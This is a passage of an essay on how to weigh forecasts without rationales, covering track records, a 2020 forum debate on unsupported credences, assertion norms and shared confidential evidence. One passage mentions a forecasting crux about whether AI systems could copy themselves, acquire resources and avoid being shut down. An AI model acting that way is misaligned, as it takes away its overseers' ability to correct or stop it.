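Without rationales, newcomers have to rely on how much forecasters' information typically overlaps. If any two forecasters share a fraction *ρ* of their information, and there are *t* reports, the best method is to add up how far each forecaster's own evidence moves the log-odds and multiply the total by 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* − 1)*ρ*). For two people who share half of their information and whose evidence takes each of them from even odds to 80%, the multiplier is 2/3, and the combined odds are about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. This is a sensible compromise between 80%, the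 answer if their information overlapped completely, and 94%, the answer if it didn't overlap at all, but a newcomer who heard their rationales might have learned that the right answer was 89% or 50%.

By the same formulas, a large crowd of bare numbers can add little. If every pair of forecasters shares half of their information, ten bare numbers are worth only 1.8 forecasters with entirely separate evidence, and a crowd of any size is worth at most two. With rationales, the same ten are worth between 2.0 and about 5.5. The gain is largest when the overlap comes from one source that everybody has read, because each additional forecaster still adds something new, and smallest when additional forecasters soon have nothing new to add.

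Writing a rationale takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues also designed a way to pay for it. A supervisor, who could be a language model, reads each report and announces an updated probability. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster earns a reward based on how much their report improved the supervisor's log score. For example, a forecaster who moves the supervisor from 50% to 80% gains 0.47 points if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right probability, the average gain is 0.19 points, so the scheme would have to pay about $26 a point to make up for $5 worth of effort.

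But this reward alone gives forecasters no reason to write a rationale. Each forecaster has already taken the earlier reports into account, so a supervisor who trusts the forecaster will copy the new probability with or without an explanation. The forecaster would earn the same reward for less work by leaving the explanation out. Later forecasters then can't tell what is new in the report, which makes the supervisor's later probabilities less accurate. To prevent this, the supervisor must commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale, so that forecasters earn nothing for a bare number.

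This rule is a way to get people to explain themselves. Bare numbers are still informative in the model, which is why the supervisor would be tempted to use them and has to promise not to. Omar isn't paying Maya and may never hear another forecast from her, so he would gain nothing by ignoring her 40%.

The model also makes strong assumptions about rationales. It assumes that a rationale reveals exactly which information its author used, that readers understand it perfectly, and that writing it never changes the author's mind. In the model, a single rationale also has no value until readers can compare it with another. Real explanations leave things out, and some of what moves a forecaster is hard to put into words. But explanations can also have benefits that the model doesn't include. People sometimes judge better when they know they will have to justify themselves, and Omar might find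 an arithmetic mistake in Maya's explanation, which can't happen in the model because its forecasters don't make mistakes.

Even within the model, forecasters have only a weak incentive to give honest rationales, because they could earn as much with a false rationale that fits their true probability. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fixing this by also rewarding forecasters for the accuracy of the supervisor's later probabilities, but they have not yet tested the scheme on people.

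### Discounting by track record

A listener who can't get a rationale may still be able to look up how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out. If the speaker's "90%" claims come true only 60% of the time, the listener should treat the next "90%" as about 60%. If an underconfident analyst's "70%" claims come true 90% of the time, the listener should adjust upward and treat the next "70%" as about 90%.

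A longer record justifies applying more of this correction. Suppose the listener initially trusts the speaker's "90%" as much as if nine of ten earlier claims had come true, which is a Beta(9,1) distribution. If three of the next five claims come true, the listener's estimate falls to 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. After 30 out of 50 it is 65%, and after 300 out of 500 it is 61%.

The listener should also ask how often such claims come true, regardless of who makes them. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If half of all similar claims come true, and 60% of those the speaker puts at 90% do, the speaker's "90%" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A listener who is at 80% on separate evidence should move from odds of 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 86%. Taking the "90%" at face value would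 lead to 36 to 1, or 97%. If 60% of all similar claims come true, the speaker's "90%" should not move the listener.

### Records that nobody scored

Many confident forecasters have no scored record, and people disagree about what should count instead. In the LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, for disparaging the forecasts on Metaculus, where he had no scored forecasts of his own. Jotto999 argued that anyone who criticises other people's scored forecasts should publish their own probabilities. The post originally said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great track record, but Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" after another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, called it an unfair exaggeration.

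Much of the argument was about Yudkowsky's response to a change in a Metaculus forecast. In April 2022, the date by which users expected an early form of general AI moved about five years closer, and he asked what the forecast would look like in three more years. A month later the date moved by a similar amount again, and he counted this as a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter pointed out that most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year move within three years. The date on Metaculus's general AI question later went from 2036 to 2043 within about two months, and then back to 2038.

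Commenters also tried to judge an old debate about AI between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall, except for his expectation that a very small team could pull far ahead of everyone else. Zack Davis thought language models had refuted one of Hanson's predictions, but warned that such judgments are too subjective to amount to a track record. People can easily explain afterwards why their own view fit events better.

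One of Yudkowsky's defenders made the reasonable point that Metaculus takes a lot of time and that its points are worth nothing. The reply was that regular forecasts would have shown how well calibrated Yudkowsky was and how he compared with others. Kokotajlo took a position in between, which illustrates how an expert can be right to trust their own judgement even when a stranger is right not to. He believed his own forecasts about advanced AI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

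An unscored success is usually weak evidence. Suppose Omar thinks that after ten years, a commentator with foresight would have a 95% chance of having some success to point to, and a commentator without foresight would have an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a success story should raise his credence in the commentator's foresight from 50% to only 54%.

A single scored bet doesn't prove much more. Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded probabilities of 8% and 16%, respectively, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise. AI systems reached gold-medal scores that year, which favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who previously thought the two views equally likely to be right should now be 67% confident in Yudkowsky's. If the AI systems had failed, the ratio would have been only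 1.1 in favour of Christiano.

### When a record can stand in for reasons

A long scored record can justify trust even when the forecaster gives no reasons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate contest.

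A listener who would accept the professionals' number on this kind of question therefore has good reason to give the bot team's number about the same weight, even without an explanation. The record is less useful for judging a single bot or bots in general. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

A forecaster with a good record may still be repeating evidence the listener already has. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. Suppose a prediction market and a bot with a perfect calibration record both give an event 80%. If the bot started from the market price and found nothing to add, the listener should stay at 80%. A listener who started from even odds and mistakenly treated the two as separate evidence would go to 94%.

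Good Judgment also stresses that the Metaculus contests use short-term questions, which limits what the results can show. If the team of the ten best bots gives a 70% chance that next month's office employment figure will be down, Omar can reasonably use that number as it stands. But the team has no comparable record on four-year questions, and neither does Maya. If the team gives a 40% chance of a 10% fall by December 2030, Omar would have to ask what the 40% is based on.

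## Whether speakers owe their evidence, and how to ask for it

Omar asks Maya what evidence her 40% is based on, and she says she doesn't have time to explain. People who exchange forecasts disagree about whether someone in Maya's position owes an answer, and in 2020 several of them argued about it at length in the comments on an internet forum.

### "Pseudo-superforcasting"

The argument took place under a July 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can. In it, Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, answered readers' questions. One reader asked how likely he thought it was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. Garfinkel put the probability "in the .1%-1% range". He didn't give his reasons there, but he had explained many of them in a podcast interview. Nobody objected,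 and Michael Aird, who kept a database of such estimates, added this one and asked which kinds of catastrophe accounted for most of the probability.

Garfinkel had found flaws in some well-known arguments about AI risk, and in another part of the discussion a reader suggested that other arguments popular in the community might deserve less trust too. A commenter, FCCC, agreed and complained of "a lot of pseudo-superforcasting", such as people writing "I have 80% confidence in this" with no evidence behind the number. FCCC thought these people were imitating sound arguments without understanding how they work.

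FCCC thought that people state credences to change other people's credences, and that a stranger's bare number should hardly do that. FCCC made an exception for superforecasters, because their good records give listeners a reason to trust their numbers. FCCC imagined a group carefully discussing some evidence when a newcomer walks in, announces a feeling about the answer and leaves. FCCC thought the group shouldn't take the newcomer seriously, and that more such visitors would make the discussion worse. FCCC also warned that people who exchange bare numbers can count the same evidence twice.

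Oliver Habryka, who runs the related forum LessWrong, replied that a person who thinks in Bayesian terms has no particular duty to add evidence to a credence. He said that giving a number often takes about a tenth of the effort of giving an explanation, and that the number can be "quite a bit of evidence" in itself. He thought that requiring evidence for every opinion would make communication much worse. He added that a speaker who can't give a number will often use a vaguer phrase instead, which helps the listener even less.

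A commenter called Linch illustrated this with someone who has barely thought about climate change but is "pretty sure" it won't cause human extinction. That person might mean 99.99% or 80%. The first leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction and the second a 1-in-5 chance, which is 2,000 times higher and would call for a very different response. Either number is more useful than "pretty sure", even without any reasons given for it.

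Linch wished more people would explain their numbers, but objected that FCCC had listed only the benefits of doing so and not the time it takes. Suppose an explanation takes 20 minutes to write and 200 people read it. It is worth writing if the average reader gains more than six seconds' worth of benefit. That is a low bar, but because the benefit goes to the readers, writers will leave out many explanations that would be worthwhile overall.

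Aird preferred a number with evidence to a number alone, and a number alone to a phrase such as "pretty sure". When he asked whether FCCC was just saying that supporting arguments are a net benefit, FCCC answered, "Basically, yeah." But FCCC still thought it was a mistake to update on a number from someone whose argument and calibration were both unknown. Aird replied that calibration is a matter of degree, so how much a listener should update depends on the speaker, and is sometimes too little to be worth the trouble.

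By then FCCC and Aird had similar views. Suppose Omar is at 20% on a claim and a stranger says "80%". If he thinks strangers are 1.2 times as likely to say this when the claim is true as when it is false, he should move to 23%. FCCC could describe that as hardly moving and Aird as a small update. FCCC suggested settling the matter by scoring all the unsupported credences on the forum, and guessed that they would be worth very little. Nobody in the thread had the results of such a test.

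### Unstated evidence and missing evidence

Another participant noticed that FCCC seemed to be making two complaints. The first, that people often give numbers without stating their evidence, is plainly true but may be harmless. The second, that they often have no evidence, would be much more worrying. FCCC replied that the original complaint was about people lacking evidence, and that some commenters openly described their numbers as first impressions.

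Garfinkel's evidence for his 0.1–1% was unstated, because anyone who wanted his reasons could listen to the interview. With a first impression, the evidence is closer to missing, although hardly anyone knows nothing. A person who has never studied climate change still knows that humans live in both deserts and the Arctic. People giving a first impression usually haven't gathered evidence to answer the particular question.

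Omar can't tell the two cases apart without asking. If Maya says, "I spent a month on it, and I can send you my notes," he knows her number is probably hard to change. If she says, "It's a first impression," he knows it probably isn't. The second reply contains no evidence about office jobs, but it is a complete and honest answer to his question. She could also say how much a few more hours of work would be likely to change her number, as Lewis recommends.

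FCCC asked why anyone should care about a credence that is only a first impression. Such a number can help someone who is choosing what to look into or collecting opinions from many people. It misleads readers who assume that more work went into it.

### Why a number sounds like a scientific claim

Habryka suggested a reason why people demand evidence for "80%" but not for "I think so". He wrote that many people see thinking something is true as part of ordinary experience, for which nobody has to produce evidence. They see thinking something is 80% likely as part of science, where probabilities come from repeated experiments or recurring frequencies. People who hold this frequency view of probability will hear a bare "80%" as a scientific result with the data left out, even when the speaker is expressing a credence and only means to say how sure they are.

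Some critics hold the view that Habryka describes. *Probabilities Without Measurements* argues that when no dataset constrains a probability, people often make one up and call it a "credence" or a "prior". According to the essay, relying on experts doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the experts. A forecaster would need grounds, it argues, for leaving out theologians who study the end of the world, since they also warn that humanity will come to an end. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has argued that for some claims about the far future, people can only make rough judgements such as "extremely likely" or "can't be ruled out".

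This is a good reason to ask where a number came from, but a weak reason to prefer words. "Extremely likely" also expresses a judgement that no dataset supports, so evidence too thin for 95% is too thin for the phrase as well. A listener who acts on the phrase still has to decide roughly what probability it means.

The journalist Ezra Klein raised a different worry on the 80,000 Hours podcast. When a writer puts "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument, readers may decide that the writer is unusually rational and believe the whole thing, instead of becoming more careful. In that case the number does harm even if it honestly reports the writer's credence. Writers can reduce this danger by briefly saying how they reached the number. For example, "60%, after reading two papers" sounds less authoritative than "60%" alone and gives the reader more information.

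One response to Klein was to report changes in credence instead of credences alone. If the commenter writes, "I was at 50%, and a survey of employers took me to 80%," readers can see that the commenter gave the survey a likelihood ratio of 4. They can then apply that ratio to their own starting point, or use a lower one if they find the survey less convincing.

### What an assertion commits a speaker to

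The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a speaker who flatly asserts a claim permits listeners to repeat it and rely on it, and becomes responsible for defending it if someone challenges it. The speaker can defend it by giving reasons or by referring the challenger to whoever made the claim first.

John MacFarlane describes three commitments that a speaker takes on. The table applies them to a flat statement and to Maya's forecast.

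| Commitment | "Office employment will fall by a tenth" | "There's a 40% chance that it will" |
|---|---|---|
| To withdraw the claim if it proves untrue | Applies if employment doesn't fall that far | No single outcome can prove it untrue, but a mistake in the reasoning can undermine it |
| To justify the claim if someone challenges it | Requires reasons to think the fall will happen | Requires reasons for 40% instead of, say, 10% or 70% |
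| To answer for the results if others rely on it | Covers people who planned for the fall | Covers people who planned for a 40% chance of it |

Maya therefore takes on similar commitments when she gives a number, but to a different claim. She hasn't said that the jobs will go, so Omar can't fairly demand that she prove they will, but he can ask why she didn't say 10%.

She might answer that she only told him how sure she was. "I'm 40% sure" can be a report about her own mind, which she knows better than he does. If that is all she asserted, she could defend it by showing that she would bet like someone with 40% credence. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, argues that speakers can assert a probability itself, and that a credence can amount to knowledge or fall short of it. On that view, "How do you know?" is a fair reply to "It's 40% likely," even though the speaker isn't certain.

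Maya's purpose in giving the number probably matters more than the grammar of her statement. If Omar is running a poll and she answers "40%", she has given him everything he asked for. If she says "40%" to persuade him to retrain as a nurse, she is inviting him to rely on her judgement, and "I only told you what I think" is a poor defence. FCCC's claim that people state credences to change other people's minds is true of the second conversation but not the first.

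Commitment accounts also allow people to speak before they have worked out their reasons. Michael Rescorla, who contrasts these accounts with the knowledge norm, holds that a speaker's main duties begin when someone challenges the claim. The speaker must then defend it or take it back. By this standard, a commenter may post a hunch but does wrong by repeating it while ignoring every objection.

Brandom and Rescorla disagree about whether a challenger needs a reason too. Brandom thinks some claims, such as "I have ten fingers", stand by default until somebody gives a reason to doubt them. Rescorla thinks speakers must defend any assertion once someone challenges it, however obvious it seems. Credences about the future of office work are not obvious in the way "I have ten fingers" is, so on either account Omar can reasonably ask Maya for her grounds.

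Omar also has a burden of proof if he does more than ask. He asserts nothing by asking "What makes you say 40%?", but he makes a claim about the evidence if he says "40% is far too high" or gives his own estimate of 20%. From Maya's base rate of 1 in 40, it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 26 to reach her 40% and almost 10 to reach his 20%. She has more to explain, but both of them owe reasons, even though people sometimes treat the lower number as the default and expect only the other side to argue.

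### When requests become a burden

A listener who is entitled to ask for evidence can still do harm by asking for it constantly, or by asking only some people.

Most people question claims they dislike more than claims they like. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the result an "isolated demand for rigour". He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody steps in the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he explains that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow he took can't be the cow they owned. The argument may be worth discussing in a philosophy class, but Heraclitus wouldn't accept it from someone who took one of his cows.

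Selective questioning distorts what a reader learns even if every question is fair. Suppose ten commenters agree with a reader about office jobs and ten disagree, and their reasons are equally good. The reader asks only the ten who disagree for evidence, and disregards the views of those who don't reply. If five reply, the reader counts ten people in agreement and five against, so an even split looks like a two-to-one majority for what the reader already believed.

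Asking for evidence also shifts work onto the speaker. "What's your evidence?" takes about five seconds to type, while a proper answer might take half an hour. If each answer only brings another question, the speaker will eventually run out of time and stop, and onlookers may mistake this for losing the argument.

Others will learn from this and keep quiet. Some will have no evidence, and FCCC wouldn't miss them, but others will be busy experts or people with long experience who find it hard to put the basis for their judgement into words. Those who still want to comment can attract fewer challenges by using vague phrases, such as "probably" instead of "80%". The forum would then have fewer claims that anyone could check.

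Moderators have to decide how much pressure on writers is too much. In August 2025 Habryka published *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, in which he banned Achmiz, a well-known critic, from LessWrong for three years. He wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to get Achmiz to become a good commenter by Habryka's standards. Achmiz answered that he disagreed with the moderators about the proper rules and norms for such a forum, and that there was no lesson he had failed to learn.

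The May 2026 essay *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* defended Achmiz as the critic its author would most want at hand when worried about a lack of rigour. "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it," the author wrote. Vaniver, whose views the essay had criticised, replied that the two sides shared the site's founding values but ranked them a bit differently. Vaniver also quoted Yudkowsky's old line that people who fail to reach a correct answer can't excuse themselves by saying they acted properly.

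The dispute was about one person's conduct in general, so it doesn't show how many requests for evidence are too many. It does show that such disputes can take a lot of time, since one moderator spent several hundred hours on this one, and that some writers value a demanding critic anyway. A writer who wants to test a long argument has good reason to welcome such a critic. Someone who posts a passing guess about office jobs hasn't asked for that much scrutiny, and one polite question is usually enough.

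### Professional forecasts without reasons

Professional forecasters often explain less than listeners might expect. In 2024 a critic who had hosted dozens of sessions with top forecasters at Google and Metaculus complained that forecasting wastes most of the value it creates, because the reasons and models are often worth more than the final numbers. One example was a forecast by 50 superforecasters about the origins of COVID-19. Good Judgment reported that they had used base rates, scientific evidence, geopolitical context and the views of intelligence agencies, but didn't report what any of these had shown. Ten of the 50 still disagreed with the majority at the end, and readers couldn't tell why.

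The critic blamed the design of tournaments, not the forecasters, who explained themselves very well in person. A tournament needs many questions to separate skill from luck. Most ask at least 30, which would take 300 hours at ten hours each. Forecasters can score better by getting each number roughly right and moving on, and the tournaments don't reward them for writing anything down. Some presenters at the critic's sessions said they spent more time preparing their talks than on a typical tournament question.

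One argument against requiring evidence is that many users need only an accurate number. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* concedes that forecasts with little or no rationale are easy to produce and often good enough, especially when people already understand the subject well. The essay ranks questions by how well people understand them. Questions that science can answer with a well-tested model, such as tomorrow's weather, are at the top. Elections and economic indicators, where combining many people's forecasts works well, are in the middle. The effects of new technologies, where experts disagree about basic causes as well as probabilities, are at the bottom.

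Next month's office employment figure is on the middle rung, so a good record may be enough without an explanation. The effect of AI on office jobs by 2030 is near the bottom, so Omar has much more reason to ask for one.

A listener who gets an explanation may still disagree with it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 concerned and sceptical participants described earlier spent an average of about 55 hours each exchanging arguments and answering dozens of forecasting questions.

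| Group | Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start, and still about 208 times at the end. The institute found little sign that the disagreement persisted because of a lack of serious engagement. Different expectations about the long term, and about how the world generally works, seemed to matter more.

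The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

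Exchanging reasons has worked better on other subjects. In a contest that Alexander ran in 2019, pairs of people with opposing views wrote joint essays on controversial questions. By the critic's count, four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion, including the pair who wrote about whether eating less slows ageing. The pairs who wrote about abortion and colonising space did not. Eight pairs is a small sample, and people who volunteer to write with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most. But the two projects suggest that Omar should expect exchanging reasons with Maya to show him where they disagree, and should not count on reaching agreement.

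### What to ask for

The critic of professional forecasts divided a good rationale into facts, reasons and models. Facts are statements a listener can check, preferably with a link to the original source. Reasons explain why the facts matter. A model combines the facts and reasons so that the listener can change one assumption and see how the answer changes.

In Maya's simple model, a 10% fall in office employment was 60% likely with a serious recession and 30% likely without one. She thought a recession was 35% likely, which made the fall 40.5% likely. If Omar thinks a recession is only 20% likely, putting his number into her model lowers the answer to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. Since his own estimate for the fall in employment is 20%, he can tell from her model, but not from her 40% alone, that they must disagree mainly about something else, such as what AI will do to office jobs in ordinary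 times.

Speakers are most likely to leave out the link between their evidence and their conclusion. Adams (2014), in *Reason-Giving In Deliberative Forums*, studied eight public meetings at which 140 Americans discussed immigration, energy or health care. He sorted their 728 comments by whether they contained a conclusion, evidence and a "warrant", which is a statement of how the evidence supports the conclusion.

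| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and evidence, but no warrant | 31.9% |
| Conclusion, evidence and warrant | 19.8% |
| Evidence alone | 18.7% |
| Conclusion alone | 6.6% |
| Conclusion and warrant, but no evidence | 5.5% |

The remaining comments were mostly questions and general remarks. Only about one in ten of the comments with a conclusion offered nothing to support it, but of those that gave both a conclusion and evidence, 62% left out the link between them. For example, a woman in El Paso said the city should use much more solar power because it has so much sun and people elsewhere do well from solar panels. She didn't say what the city would gain, such as cleaner air or cheaper electricity, so anyone who doubted that the benefits exceeded the costs had nothing to reply to.

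Adams did all the sorting himself, and the participants were unusually well-educated volunteers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. People also leave out links that their listeners can easily fill in, which does no harm among friends who think alike. His practical advice still seems sound. Moderators don't need to prompt people for evidence, because people usually offer it unasked, but they should ask how the evidence leads to the conclusion.

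In a forecast, the missing link is the reason for the likelihood ratio. The commenter gave the employer survey a ratio of 4, perhaps because firms that announce cuts usually make them. A reader who thinks managers announce cuts mainly to please investors could accept the survey and still give it a ratio close to 1. The reader could uncover this disagreement by asking "Why does the survey point that way?" but not by asking "What's your source?"

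If a speaker finds it hard to explain a credence, the listener can ask what would change it, which may be easier to answer. In an example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an expert first gives an event a 10% chance without much thought. The expert then considers a related development and estimates how likely it is, how likely the event would be if the development happened, and how likely the event would be if it didn't. Together these estimates imply 13%. They could be 20%, 45% and 5%, for instance, because 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5% = 13%. The expert now has a better-considered number, and the listener knows to watch for that development.

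Some developments are much more worth asking about than others. Suppose Maya would go from 40% to 60% if entry-level hiring fell again next year and to 20% if it didn't, and thinks the two equally likely. She would also go from 40% to 76% if a large bank replaced most of its office staff with AI, but she gives that only a 10% chance, and would drop only to 36% if it didn't. The hiring figures would move her estimate by 20 percentage points on average, and news about the bank by about 7. If Omar has time to ask about only one, he should ask about hiring.

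People can also swap lists of such developments and give their own probabilities for the items on each other's lists. In a small test at a forecasting event in 2023, people rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those from the participants, without knowing which were the model's. Much stronger models are now available, so a listener who can't think what to ask could reasonably start by asking one for suggestions.

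*Is it the speaker's own view?* A stated probability may combine what the speaker worked out with what they heard from others. Suppose Maya would be at 30% on her own evidence, but moved to 40% because she saw 50% on a forecasting site. If Omar has already taken the site's forecast into account, he needs her 30%, not her 40%. If she is only repeating someone else's number, she can refer him to that person for the reasons, as Brandom allows.

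The way Omar asks will affect what he hears. "How could you possibly know that?" may make Maya defensive. He could instead say, "I'm at 20%, so what have you seen that I haven't?", which gives her his own estimate and makes clear that he wants evidence he doesn't already have. He can add that "just a hunch" is a good answer. He should also ask the same question of people who agree with him.

### Evidence that cannot be shared

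Sometimes the speaker has good evidence but can't reveal it. It may come from a private conversation, belong to an employer or be dangerous to publish. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had seen internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

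Readers therefore have the conclusion but not the best reasons for it. They can still ask how likely METR would be to publish that conclusion if it were wrong. METR had seen the data, and it had said that an earlier Anthropic report understated the acceleration, which suggests it was willing to contradict the company. Suppose a reader begins with a 30% credence that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and thinks METR would be 90% likely to report this if it were true and 15% likely if it were false. The ratio of those two likelihoods is 6, so the reader's credence should rise to 72%.

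But readers can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the estimate, and the company under assessment chose what to hide. Readers also can't tell how much the evidence overlaps with what they already know. If a second evaluator saw the same data and agreed, their agreement would help rule out a mistake by METR but would not count as a second body of evidence.

An individual speaker can follow METR's example on a smaller scale. Maya might have seen her firm's plans to cut staff. She can tell Omar that part of her evidence is confidential, say roughly what kind it is, and give him two numbers: 40% with that evidence and 25% without it. These tell him that she gives the confidential part a likelihood ratio of 2, and he can decide how far to trust her about it. She can also explain the 25% in full. If the decision is important enough, someone they both trust could look at the plans and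 tell Omar whether the plans support what she says.

A speaker can abuse this, because people who have no evidence can also say "I can't tell you why." Omar should give Maya's claim more weight if her job would plausibly let her see such plans, and if her earlier hints of this kind turned out to be right.

### The office-jobs comment, rewritten

The original comment was "AI will wipe out a lot of office jobs in the next few years, 80%." Suppose the commenter meant that the total number of office jobs would fall by any amount. A version that gives readers most of what they might ask for is only a few sentences long:

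> I'm 80% sure that the US will have fewer jobs in finance and insurance, information, and professional and business services in December 2030 than in December 2026, going by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates. I think AI will be a big part of the reason, but the 80% doesn't depend on that. I was at 50% until I read a survey in which many large employers said they planned to cut office staff, and I believe them because firms that announce cuts usually make them. This is my own view after an evening's reading. I'll drop to about 60% if entry-level hiring recovers next year and rise to about 90% if it doesn't.

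The actual comment would link to the survey. Readers who have already seen it will find little new evidence here, but others can look it up and decide whether employers' plans deserve so much weight. The last sentence also lets readers work out how likely the commenter thinks it is that hiring will recover. For 60% and 90% to average out at 80%, that chance must be one in three, and anyone who thinks a recovery is more likely can dispute that estimate.

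The commenter may not want to spend ten minutes on a comment that few people will read, but it takes less than a minute to write "80% that there'll be fewer US office jobs in 2030 than now, mostly because of one survey of employers, and I could easily change my mind."
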